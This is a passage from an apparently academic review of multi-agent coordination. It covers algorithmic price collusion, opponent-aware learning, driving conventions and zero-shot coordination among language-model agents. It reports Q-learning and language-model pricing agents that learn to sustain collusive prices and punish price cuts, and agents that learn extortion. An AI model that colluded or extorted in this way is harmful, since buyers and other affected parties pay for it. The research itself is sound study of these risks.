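Calvano and colleagues compare the profits with two benchmarks. The competitive benchmark is the Nash equilibrium of a single period. The monopoly benchmark is the pair of prices with the highest total profit. If π is the average profit per seller, πᴺ the competitive profit and πᴹ the monopoly profit, the profit gain is

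(π − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ).

The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% across all the learning rates and exploration schedules tested. In the main experiment it was 85%, and the most common price among pairs whose two agents settled on the same price was 1.78. The demand formula gives these values for that price and the two benchmarks. Buyers' surplus is a standard measure of how much customers gain from being able to buy the products.

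| | Price | Profit per seller | Profit gain | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0% | 0.715 |
| Common learned price | 1.78 | 0.323 | 87% | 0.440 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 0.337 | 100% | 0.327 |

Jointly optimal behaviour by the sellers harms buyers. When the price rises from 1.47 to 1.78, the two sellers together gain 0.200 and buyers lose 0.275. The sum of the agents' returns leaves out everyone who is not an agent in the game, including the buyers, who benefit here when the sellers fail to coordinate.

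High prices could also result from poor learning. Calvano and colleagues therefore use the word "collusion" only for high prices that the sellers maintain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. To test for this, they took programs that had finished learning, forced one to cut its price for a single period, and watched how both responded.

If both sellers charge 1.78, the most profitable cut for one of them is to about 1.61, which raises its profit for that period by 10%. When the experiment forced one program to make this cut, the other cut its own price to about 1.54. Both then raised their prices again, and in most cases the punishment ended after five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the seller's discounted profits by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both programs cut their prices further, which would be hard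 to explain if they were just drifting back to their earlier prices.

Two further checks support the same conclusion. The profit gain dropped to 16% at a discount factor of 0.35, which gives future profits too little weight for punishment to deter the programs. The coarse list of prices can account for about 12% by itself. No theorem guarantees that two Q-learners reach an equilibrium in such a game, but in about half the sessions both programs were playing exact best responses to each other. On average, a program's return was only 0.2% below the maximum possible.

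### What happens with a new rival

The prices that the programs learn to charge, and the punishments that sustain them, differ from run to run. Calvano and colleagues re-paired trained programs with partners from other runs, with random exploration turned off but learning left on. The profit gain initially fell from 85% to about 20%.

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, centred their study on this kind of test. They used nearly the same market, with 20 prices and eight cost levels from 1 to 1.7. For each cost level they trained many pairs, which reached average profit gains of 70% to 87%. They then froze the policies, paired sellers from different runs, and started each new pair from random prices.

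When the two runs differed only in their random seed, the gain disappeared and average profits were at the competitive level. Letting the frozen policies play longer did not restore the gain. The random starting prices probably explain little of this result, because in Calvano and colleagues' version of the market, 92% of original pairs returned to their usual prices from every possible starting point.

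In a second test, each seller kept its own cost but faced a rival whose cost differed from its training partner's. Eschenbaum and colleagues set demand so that the new rival changed which prices were best but not how much profit was available. The profit gain fell by an average of 72%, calculated with the same formula as for laser tag. Sellers with lower costs than their rivals earned most of the remaining gain. They may have earned it by undercutting rivals that had learned to charge more, rather than by cooperating.

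Pairs that had settled on identical prices during training could still respond differently to other prices. In one example, two pairs charged the same high price, but only one always returned to it after a disturbance. When Eschenbaum and colleagues combined one seller from each pair, the new pair had several possible outcomes, none of which was the high price both sellers had charged in training. A policy's usual behaviour is therefore weak evidence of whether it will work with a new partner, because that depends mostly on responses the original pair no longer uses.

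### Robust high prices with fewer observations

Eschenbaum and colleagues then let each seller's program respond only to its own last price. This produced high profits in only some settings, mainly those with higher costs, but where profits were high, they stayed almost the same with an unfamiliar rival. Their explanation is that a program with less information has to learn simpler patterns, which do not depend on the details of one rival's strategy.

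The stability also follows almost directly from the design. A frozen policy that responds only to its own last price produces the same sequence of prices from a given start whatever the rival does, so it cannot punish a price cut. If two such sellers charge well above the competitive level, either could earn more by undercutting, so their policies are not best responses to each other. Like the agents trained by off-belief learning in Hanabi, they work with partners they did not train with partly because they forgo profitable changes. The sellers did worse when they continued to learn than when their policies stayed fixed, which is consistent with each learning to undercut the other.

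The result matters for competition law because firms could choose similar restrictions without agreeing on any price. Each firm would train its own program separately, as in zero-shot coordination, but with a shared general approach. Eschenbaum and colleagues therefore advise regulators to watch for firms coordinating on how they design pricing algorithms.

### Disagreements about how robust learned collusion is

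Researchers disagree about how much a change of rival protects buyers. Both pricing studies found that high profits returned if programs paired with a new rival kept learning. Calvano and colleagues emphasise that this took less than a tenth of the original training time, although the final profit gain was somewhat lower. Eschenbaum and colleagues consider this retraining too slow to be practical.

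With typical settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed 850,000 periods to finish learning. If prices changed every five minutes, that would take about eight years, and even a tenth of it would take ten months. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) also points out that a firm that explored as freely as these programs do would lose substantial profits. Faster methods may reduce both problems. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that programs with neural networks learned collusive strategies faster than Q-learning programs did, but only in some runs.

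Studies also differ on how the information a program observes affects collusion. In *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, Possnig (2023) analyses sellers that choose quantities and learn by an actor-critic method, which stores a policy and an estimate of its value separately. He proves that their long-run policies correspond to stable points of a differential equation. If the sellers respond only to the last market price, they can learn the competitive equilibrium. With certain richer information, they never settle on that equilibrium and have a positive probability of reaching a collusive one. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that less information made high prices more robust, but they studied what happens when one seller is replaced, whereas Possnig studies which equilibrium two sellers reach while learning together. Richer information may therefore help sellers learn to collude while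 making their collusion less likely to survive a change of partner.

Differences between sellers do not always protect buyers from collusion. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reviews evidence that collusion is fragile, but finds in its own experiments that unequal pricing technology can increase collusion.

Evidence from real markets cannot settle whether pricing algorithms learn to cooperate. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by 28% in local markets with two stations after both adopted pricing software. Prices did not change in local monopolies, so the software seems to have weakened competition. But firms rarely disclose how their programs work, so it is unclear whether these programs learned to cooperate or followed rules that had the same effect. According to the review, the size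 of the threat to competition in other markets is still disputed.

### Sellers that use language models

The question takes a new form with language models because they can start setting prices without long training in the market. Fish and colleagues tested whether such agents reach high prices without being told to collude, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that the agents did so within a few dozen periods after a short instruction to maximise profit.

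*Who Leads and Who Collects* also examines markets that mix models from different companies, and finds that mixing by itself does not reduce collusion. A single participant can determine how high or how stable prices are. DeepSeek's model takes the largest share of the gains, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT, and the models most likely to raise prices receive the least.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reaches a less worrying conclusion about sellers that value future profits differently. The less patient seller has more reason to undercut, so high prices are harder to maintain. The two studies are compatible, since models from different companies can be equally patient, and instructions can make models from the same company value the future differently.

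### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

Designers want agents with different interests to cooperate reliably when cooperation benefits everyone affected. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced an influential early method for this in "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (LOLA). An ordinary policy gradient learner treats its partner's policy as fixed, whereas a LOLA learner assumes that its partner is about to take a learning step and accounts for how its own policy will influence that step.

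Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two policies, and V₁ and V₂ the agents' expected returns. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA instead increases

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂.

Here ∇₂V₂ is the direction in which agent 2 would change its parameters to raise its own return, and η is the size of its step. To a first approximation, agent 1 then moves in the direction

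∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second, ∇₁∇₂V₂ describes how a change in agent 1's policy would alter what agent 2 learns, and ∇₂V₁ describes how that would affect agent 1's return. For example, if agent 1 responds to cooperation with cooperation, agent 2 has a reason to learn to cooperate, and the second term includes the resulting benefit to agent 1.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each agent receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 0 and the other receives −3. Each policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

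| Pair | First agent's average reward | Second agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner and ordinary learner | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| Ordinary learner and LOLA learner | −1.54 | −1.28 |
| LOLA learner and LOLA learner | −1.04 | −1.04 |

Ordinary learners almost always ended up defecting, while pairs of LOLA learners mostly learned tit-for-tat. An agent earns more by using LOLA, whichever learner its partner uses. Agents from separate runs that both learned tit-for-tat would also cooperate with each other, because tit-for-tat has no arbitrary pattern like the turns in run B.

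LOLA also needs the partner's parameters, or an estimate of them based on the partner's behaviour. In a larger game, where cooperation meant collecting coins of one's own colour, about 80% of the coins LOLA learners collected were their own colour when they had direct access to the parameters, and about 60% when they used estimates. Collecting coins indiscriminately would give 50%.

*COLA* (2022) points out a further weakness in basic LOLA, which assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner. When two LOLA learners train together, each is therefore wrong about the other. If the partner's policy is already fixed, there is no learning step to influence.

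### Training agents to infer their partner's strategy

A more recent method does not specify how the partner learns. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that can remember a whole episode of 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its episodes with another learner and half with a fixed policy that had five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. The agent was not told which kind of partner it had, so it had to infer the partner's strategy from the partner's actions and adapt within the episode.

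The learners came to cooperate with each other, but they ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues removed the fixed partners, or kept them but told the agent whom it was facing. In this experiment, training with varied partners was therefore not enough, and the agents also needed a reason to learn about their partners during play.

Weis and colleagues explain the result by training agents in stages.

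1. An agent trained only with the random fixed policies learned to identify its partner's strategy and move towards a best response within the episode.
2. They froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned extortion: it used the first agent's readiness to adapt to draw it into cooperating while keeping a larger share of the reward.
3. They then trained two extorting agents together. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within episodes and then through changes to their policies.

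The mechanism resembles LOLA's, but the learning that an agent influences now takes place during play, which makes it more relevant to agents whose parameters are fixed after training. The evidence so far comes from one small game, and the learners that cooperated had trained in the same population, so it does not show that they would cooperate with learners from another run. If the method extends to new partners, pricing programs could use it to restore high prices with unfamiliar rivals, at their customers' expense.

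## Driving: shared and conflicting conventions on the road

Choosing a side of the road is a real-world version of the left-right game, but maps, traffic laws and recordings of human drivers already provide a solution that separate designers can use. In one study, two language models that had learned different countries' driving rules usually blocked an ambulance. But in another, driving policies from different training runs did almost exactly as well together as policies from the same run.

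### Two language models and an ambulance

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, simulated a two-lane road where an ambulance approaches from behind. Two versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model several generations old by 2026, controlled the vehicles in its way. One had learned the US rule of making way by moving right, and the other the Indian rule of moving left. GPT-4 Vision described each scene in words, and each driver model replied with an action, such as moving to the right lane or keeping its speed. A trial counted as a failure if conflicting moves blocked the ambulance.

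| Pair of models | Failures in 40 trials | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| One specialised in US rules, one in Indian rules | 31 | 77.5% |
| Both unspecialised | 2 | 5.0% |

If the trials were independent, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals, about 62% to 88% for the specialised pair and 1% to 17% for the unspecialised pair, do not overlap.

Each model in the experiment learned to reproduce answers to questions about one country's rules. GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers, and the researchers reviewed them. The experiment involved no reinforcement learning, and the models did not practise together. The researchers deliberately chose two conflicting conventions, whereas training runs in Hanabi settle on different conventions by accident. Two models that always followed their own rule would presumably have blocked the ambulance every time. The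 result shows that such models can keep to their rules even when this defeats a shared goal.

Hammond and colleagues do not report results for a pair of models specialised separately in the same country's rules, which would have been a useful comparison. If two models trained on US rules rarely failed, the conflict between the rules would be the likely cause of the 77.5% failure rate. If they failed often, the extra training might have made the models worse drivers. Hammond and colleagues also caution that their simple test may not reflect real driving, which involves complex sensors and continuous control.

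### Driving policies for a new city

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) introduces NOMAD, a four-step method that uses reinforcement learning to adapt a driving policy from one city to another.

1. Train a policy to imitate recorded human drivers in the first city, for example Boston.
2. Build a simulator of the second city, for example Singapore, from its lane map, speed limits and approximate traffic density.
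3. Let copies of the policy control all the moving vehicles, and continue training with independent PPO. A vehicle earns 1 for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.
4. During this training, penalise the policy for departing from the imitation policy.

The Boston policy reached its destination in only 42% of cases in Singapore. After adaptation, the figure was over 90%.

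Wang and colleagues ran the adaptation five times for each pair of cities, with different random seeds. They selected the saved policies with the best trade-offs between success and realism, and tested every run with every other. Success is the share of vehicles that reach their destination within nine seconds. Realism, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how closely speed, spacing and position on the road match recordings of human drivers in the second city. In Singapore, the recorded human trajectories score 0.86. The table shows averages over all the selected stages of training.

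| Adaptation | Success, same run | Success, different runs | Realism, same run | Realism, different runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston to Singapore | 90.9% | 90.9% | 0.766 | 0.765 |
| Singapore to Boston | 82.7% | 82.5% | 0.735 | 0.734 |
| Singapore to Pittsburgh | 83.0% | 82.9% | 0.725 | 0.724 |

Mixing runs did not lower the success rate by more than half a percentage point at any stage. In the Singapore-to-Boston runs, mixed pairs scored lower at 12 of the 17 selected stages and higher at none, so mixing may reduce success very slightly. But all 17 stages come from the same five runs, so they are not independent tests.

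### How a penalty can fix a convention

Wang and colleagues attribute this compatibility to human driving data. Every run started from the same imitation policy, and the penalty kept it from moving far away. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for an observation o is

D = Σ π⁰(a | o) ln[π⁰(a | o)/π(a | o)], summed over the actions a.

Here π⁰ is the imitation policy and π is the policy in training. D is zero if the two policies are identical. It grows without limit as π's probability of choosing an action that π⁰ sometimes takes approaches zero, so the penalty is highest for giving up human habits. Training maximises the usual PPO objective minus λ times the average of D over the situations the vehicles encounter. Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.08.

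The left-right game shows how this can select a convention. Suppose people go left 90% of the time, and each agent receives 1 for a match minus λD. If both agents currently go left with probability x, each gains by going left more often whenever

2x − 1 + λ(0.9/x − 0.1/(1 − x)) > 0.

The first part, 2x − 1, is the incentive to match the partner, and the second is the pull towards human behaviour. Together they determine where two gradual learners end up.

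| λ | Where learning can settle | Starting points that lead to left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always left, or always right | x above 50% |
| 0.1 | Left 99% of the time, or left 12% of the time | x above 39% |
| 0.2 | Left 98% of the time | All |

A shared starting policy is enough in this game even without a penalty, because learners that start at 90% left move towards always going left. A strong enough penalty also works by itself, since it removes the other convention altogether. A weak penalty leaves both conventions possible, so the starting point still matters. (The values of λ in this example are not comparable with the 0.08 in the driving study, where the rewards have a different scale and each episode has 90 steps.)

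### What else the driving runs shared

Human data probably does not explain how the runs agreed on a side of the road. When Wang and colleagues moved the policy that imitated Singapore drivers to Boston, where traffic keeps right, it kept left and in one example caused a head-on collision. The penalty therefore favoured the wrong side, yet the vehicles in that example kept right after adaptation. The map is a more likely explanation, because it gives the direction of traffic. The simulator also starts vehicles in lanes and places their destinations further along the route, so a policy that drives on the wrong side is more likely to collide or miss its destination. The shared human policy may still have determined finer conventions, such as who gives way at a narrow gap.

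The task may also require little coordination. The median test scene in Singapore has three vehicles, and the median share of vehicles moving at the start is only half. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. Off-road failures fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, while collision failures fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. If good driving in these scenes depends mostly on the road, changing partners will reduce performance only slightly, as in the gathering task from the laser tag study.

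The success score could also hide some coordination failures. A collision does not end an episode, so a vehicle can crash, continue to its destination and still count as a success. The realism score includes collisions, but it combines them with eight other measures.

Wang and colleagues trained another five policies from scratch in Singapore, without the imitation policy or the penalty. These reached their destinations about 99% of the time, but their realism levelled off at 0.65 to 0.70, compared with about 0.76 for the adapted policies. The paper gives no results for pairing policies from different runs in this group, so the experiment shows that human data made driving more realistic, but not that it made separate runs compatible.

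A further test replaced all but one vehicle with recordings of human drivers. Success fell, although realism rose. Wang and colleagues suggest that their policies had come to rely on other vehicles responding to a merge or giving way in return, which recordings cannot do. Policies that are compatible across training runs will therefore not necessarily be as successful in human traffic.

### Stronger evidence for shared data

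An earlier experiment shows more directly that shared data can determine which convention agents adopt. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained groups of ten agents to cross a grid of roads, with each agent seeing only its surroundings. Agents trained in separate runs learned to drive on different sides of the road. They earned high rewards with their training partners but lower rewards with partners that used the other side.

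Lerer and Peysakhovich then gave new agents a few examples of what an existing group did in particular situations. The agents trained with one another as before, but their objective now included

λ Σ ln π(a | s), summed over the examples,

where a is the action the group took in state s. This rewards an agent for giving high probability to the group's actions. With only a few examples per agent, the newcomers learned the group's convention and earned almost as much as agents that had trained with the group. Agents that only imitated the examples did not. The examples were too few to teach an agent to drive, but they were enough to determine which of the two conventions it would learn.

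The designers in this experiment wanted an agent to fit into an existing group. The same method should help two designers who train separately, because agents that both learn one group's convention will be compatible with each other. The method can go wrong if the data influences training permanently. Lerer and Peysakhovich describe five agents that each choose A or B and are rewarded for every other agent that makes the same choice. Forcing one agent to choose A creates a new equilibrium in which the other four choose B. Gradually reducing λ, the weight given to the data, to zero avoids this, although a constant λ caused no such problem in their experiments.

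In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human data a Kullback-Leibler penalty needs. They used the same kind of penalty as Wang and colleagues but trained the driving policy from scratch, so any benefit came from the penalty. They tested each policy among recordings of human road users. Because a recorded vehicle may hit the policy's vehicle from behind, they separately counted the collisions that the policy caused.

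| Human driving data | All collisions | Collisions the policy caused | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

With thirty minutes of human data, the policy caused two thirds fewer collisions, and more data brought little further reduction. With only ten minutes, total collisions rose, perhaps because that was too little data to guide the policy well. All the policies trained with human data also left the road more often than the policy trained without it. The partners in this test were recorded human drivers, so the results support using human data for driving among people but do not measure how well policies from separate training runs drive together.

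### Separating the possible causes

The ambulance and city studies both fit the thesis that separately trained agents can work well together when something they share determines which convention they follow. Comparing the two studies does not test that thesis, because they differ in too many other ways. One used language models that chose manoeuvres from written descriptions, while the other used small networks that adjusted a vehicle's position ten times a second. The ambulance study counted blocked ambulances, and the city study counted vehicles that reached their destinations.

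A shared starting point does not distinguish the two studies, because the two specialised language models also had one, GPT-3.5. Their further training then taught them opposite rules. The outcome depends on whether the agents still share a convention when training ends. In the city study, every run within a setting had the same map, reward and penalty, so nothing pushed the runs towards different rules.

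To isolate the effect of the starting policy, researchers could train several runs under each of four conditions:

| | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Start from the imitation policy | NOMAD | Effect of the start alone |
| Start from scratch | Effect of the penalty alone | Neither |

Researchers would keep the maps, reward and amount of training the same, pair all the runs within each condition, and compare how much reward is lost. The test scenes should require vehicles to negotiate, such as on a road too narrow for two cars to pass, and the results should include collisions. If runs with neither form of human data also lost no reward, the map or the task would be enough to explain their compatibility. If they did lose reward, researchers would still have to check whether the cause was conflicting conventions or unfamiliar situations, as in Overcooked.

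Another test would vary the human starting policy. Wang and colleagues adapted policies from both Boston and Singapore to Pittsburgh, so researchers could pair a Boston-derived policy with a Singapore-derived one on the same Pittsburgh roads. If these mixed pairs did worse than same-origin pairs, and both kinds of same-origin pair drove equally well, the human starting policies would probably have passed on different conventions.

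## Language-model agents: partners built by different developers

The two driving models that blocked the ambulance had been deliberately taught opposite rules. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) paired language models from different companies in small cooperative games and found that such models can also settle on conflicting conventions that nobody taught them.

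These models had no training on the games. Each read a description of the rules and then acted. No learning process had found a best response to any partner, so the guarantee that lapses in the earlier cases never existed here. Two models' conventions can still conflict, even if each convention is workable.

To compare their results with earlier work, Hayler and colleagues treat each policy a model writes as the counterpart of one training run. The comparison is loose because separate training runs usually start from different random networks, while two policies written by the same model come from the same network. Models from different companies have probably also learned from much of the same text, which could help them agree.

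### The Cat and Dog game

Hu and colleagues devised this game for their work on off-belief learning. Alice sees a cat or a dog, with equal probability. Bob is behind a wall and has to guess which it is. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side, leave it off, remove the wall or end the game. Both players receive the same reward.

| Alice's choice | What Bob does | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | Nothing | 1 |
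| Removes the wall, at a cost of 5 | Sees the animal and names it | 5 |
| Uses the light (on or off) | Guesses correctly | 10 |
| Uses the light (on or off) | Guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Uses the light (on or off) | Declines to guess | 0.5 |

"On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good conventions, and each earns 10 if both players follow it. If Bob is equally likely to follow either one and always guesses, signalling earns an average of ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0, while removing the wall always earns 5.

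More generally, if Bob reads the signal correctly with probability p, using the light earns 20p − 10 on average. Alice should use it only if p is above 75%. Bob should guess only if he is more than 52.5% sure, since declining earns 0.5.

Removing the wall is also part of an equilibrium. If Bob declines to guess whenever he sees only the light, Alice cannot gain by signalling with the light, and Bob cannot gain by guessing at a signal he doesn't understand. This equilibrium earns half the maximum but works between strangers, much as the 0.9 lever does.

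### Two kinds of agent, nine tasks

A text agent is a language model that receives the rules, its role and the history so far, and replies with one action. A code agent is a model that writes a program for both roles before play begins. Both kinds of agent were told that their partners would be independently generated, and were asked to score well with them.

The nine tasks each isolate a particular difficulty.

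- Cat and Dog tests whether agents take the safe option when they share no convention.
- Ad hoc conventions is a ten-round version with levers instead of animals and shapes instead of the light, so the players can establish a code as they go. Perfect signalling earns 100 and revealing the answer every time earns 50. In a harder version, Alice presses buttons without knowing which shape each one shows Bob.
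- In Tiny Hanabi, the first player's move can tell the second which of two cards the first player holds. The original has one best convention, worth 10. A modified version has two, plus a safe option worth 8.
- In the narrow tunnel, two agents swap ends, but the middle has room for only one.
- In the brittle bridge, both agents must cross, but the bridge collapses if they are on it together for more than one turn.
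- In the matrix game, one player picks a row and the other a column of an 11 × 11 table with many equally good cells.
- In permuted levers, the players try to pull the same one of five levers over ten rounds, but each sees the levers numbered differently.

### Programs that work mainly with themselves

The table gives average scores for programs written by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2. In the first column of scores, one program controls both players. The last column gives the scores when the models also received a set of written principles, explained below.

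| Task | Same program | Same model, different programs | Different models | Different models, with principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 | 4.46 |
| Ad hoc conventions | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Ad hoc conventions, hidden buttons | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 | 43.7 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 | 6.55 |
| Tiny Hanabi, modified | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 | 7.10 |
| Brittle bridge | −184.6 | −86.3 | −146.9 | −93.4 |
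| Narrow tunnel | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 | −16.0 |
| Matrix game | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Permuted levers | 4.58 | 6.10 | 5.49 | 5.92 |

In Cat and Dog, programs from different models averaged −0.51, close to the value of a coin toss and far below the safe payoff of 5. Programs by Gemini matched each other perfectly, and programs by GPT-5.2 almost did, but both models' programs averaged below zero when paired with those by other companies' models. Programs by Claude averaged −7.50 with one another. Each of these same-model averages comes from only three pairs of programs, so the differences between models are uncertain.

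The reasoning given with the programs shows how the conventions clashed. In ad hoc conventions, Grok matched shapes to levers in the order in which the prompt listed them, which made the square mean blue. Gemini sorted both lists alphabetically, which made the circle mean blue. DeepSeek used the square to mean "same lever as last time". In the narrow tunnel, GPT-5.2 gave priority to the agent heading right and Claude to the agent heading left. Depending on which end each starts from, the two either both wait or both try to enter and block each other. Hayler and colleagues cite a video of two Waymo robotaxis hesitating at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through.

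The same-program scores help distinguish clashing conventions from incompetence. On the brittle bridge, Grok's programs averaged −9 when one program controlled both agents but −172.5 when paired with other models' programs. DeepSeek's averaged −598 even when one program controlled both agents. One of DeepSeek's programs had an elaborate rule for deciding who should go first, which failed even when both agents followed it.

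In permuted levers, the programs did better with a different partner than with a copy of themselves. One program written by Claude copied its partner's last choice if that lever had a higher number than its own, and otherwise repeated its own choice. Because the levers are numbered differently for each player, two copies of this program can both switch at once and keep swapping levers indefinitely, like the two copiers in the left-right game. A partner with a different rule can break this pattern.

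### Signals without a meaning

Text agents had a further problem in Cat and Dog. To estimate their policies, Hayler and colleagues prompted each model 100 times from the same position. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on whether they saw the cat or the dog, so even a partner that knew their policy exactly could not tell from the light which animal they had seen. Code agents' signals are at least consistent, probably because a code agent has to specify what it would do for both animals, while a text agent responds only to the one it sees.

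When two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast played each other, they averaged −0.75 and failed in 53% of games. Two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 and failed in 9%, mainly because GPT-5.2 removed the wall about three quarters of the time.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the convention "on means cat", which worked with copies of itself but not with other models. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini played Alice and wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other". It considered removing the wall, but decided that 10 was much better than 5 and that "on" usually goes with the first option, cat. GPT-5.2, as Bob, reasoned that the natural convention was "on means dog", because turning on a light resembles a warning. It guessed dog, and the pair lost 10. GPT-5.2's reasoning did not mention declining to guess.

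If a model consistently treats the same convention as the natural one, it should be able to earn 10 with a copy of itself. Hayler and colleagues tested this by telling each model that its partner was an identical instance, and coordination got worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, down from 75%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of the animal. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had removed the wall more than 95% of the time, but now did so only about half the time when they saw a dog.

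These results could arise because the models fail to notice that no convention exists, or because they reason poorly about what a partner will believe. Hayler and colleagues think both contribute but say their experiments cannot separate the two.

### When names help and when they hurt

Language models are influenced by the labels in a game, which reinforcement learning agents usually treat as meaningless. In modified Tiny Hanabi, agents from different models averaged 9.53, above the 8 from the safe option, because most of them independently matched move A to card 1 and move C to card 2. Other-play would have taken the safe option. The game has nearly the same structure as Cat and Dog, so the difference in results comes mainly from the labels.

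Labels can also lead agents away from the best solution. In the original Tiny Hanabi, the only convention that always earns 10 matches A to card 2 and C to card 1, the reverse of alphabetical order. Some programs used this convention and others followed alphabetical order, and different models playing together averaged 6.48. In another game, one lever gave a slightly higher reward (1.01) than the rest, while a different lever was marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini reliably chose the one with the higher reward.

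An order based on names also depends on the language. In English, *cat* comes before *dog*, but in German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat). Translating the rules into German, or replacing "on" and "off" with "red" and "blue", changed how often several models removed the wall, even though the payoffs stayed the same.

Text agents used meaning well in Hint-Guess, where a player shows one of its own cards to indicate a target card in its partner's hand. They inferred, as people do, that a player who could have shown an exact match but didn't must mean a different card. Code agents did poorly because they replaced such inferences with numbering schemes. In a small version of Hanabi, however, text agents scored well below the 7.7 out of 9 that reinforcement learning agents had reached. In one game, Gemini gave a hint that pointed out both a useful card and a useless one. GPT-5.2 assumed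 that partners hint only at useful cards, played the useless one and lost the team's only life.

Reasoning about both players at once can also avoid traps like the one in the climbing game. In one test, Alice's jump makes sense only if Bob's lever releases a trampoline rather than a tiger, so Bob can infer from her jump that it is safe to pull. It is an equilibrium for Alice never to jump and Bob never to pull, and two common multi-agent learning algorithms usually end up at that equilibrium. Several language models worked out the better solution from the rules.

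### Newer models and more reasoning

More capable models did not reliably coordinate better. The table shows how often three newer models removed the wall when they played Alice, under different limits on how much they could reason before answering.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

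More reasoning helped all three, Claude Opus 5 most of all. But GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. For the smaller GPT-5 mini, more reasoning reduced the average score from 3.23 to 0.86, because it more often concluded that its partner would share its convention. Grok 4.1 Fast's scores also fell, but by less than their margin of error.

How often a model removes the wall does not fully measure coordination. If most models used the same signal, so that a partner read it correctly more than 75% of the time, using the light would be better. A test with actual partners showed no such agreement, with the 16 ordered pairings of Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 averaging about 3.3.

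### Written coordination principles

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text of general principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, and include it in their agents' prompts. Their handwritten version instructs an agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. It gives two tests for this, which are whether a different, equivalent signalling convention could replace the one the agent is using, and whether players in symmetric positions could swap roles. The text does not mention any particular game, so it fits Treutlein and colleagues' proposal that designers share high-level ideas but not the details of a solution.

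The principles worked very well in Cat and Dog, where all 16 pairings of the four models above scored exactly 5 in every game. Examples of successful coordination in other games worked less well. With them, the pairings averaged about 4.3, and individual results ranged from −1 to 7.

Results for the other tasks were mixed. With the principles, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast failed less often in six of the nine tasks, and copies of GPT-5.2 in five. But fewer failures did not always mean a higher average score. In ad hoc conventions, Grok's failure rate fell from 4% to 0, but its average score also fell, from 95.8 to 50, because the agents revealed the answer in every round and never built a code. GPT-5.2's average score rose in only three tasks and fell in six, although some of the changes were small. On the brittle bridge, the principles made Grok's agents wait for each other, and their failure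 rate rose from 14% to 30%.

Among the nine tasks, the principles clearly helped code agents only in Cat and Dog. In modified Tiny Hanabi, they lowered the average score between different models from 9.53 to 7.10, which is below the reward for the safe option. The score fell because the principles discourage arbitrary conventions, which are useful when partners happen to share them, as these models did. Hayler and colleagues still consider excessive caution preferable to catastrophic failure, and note that off-belief learning has the same weakness.

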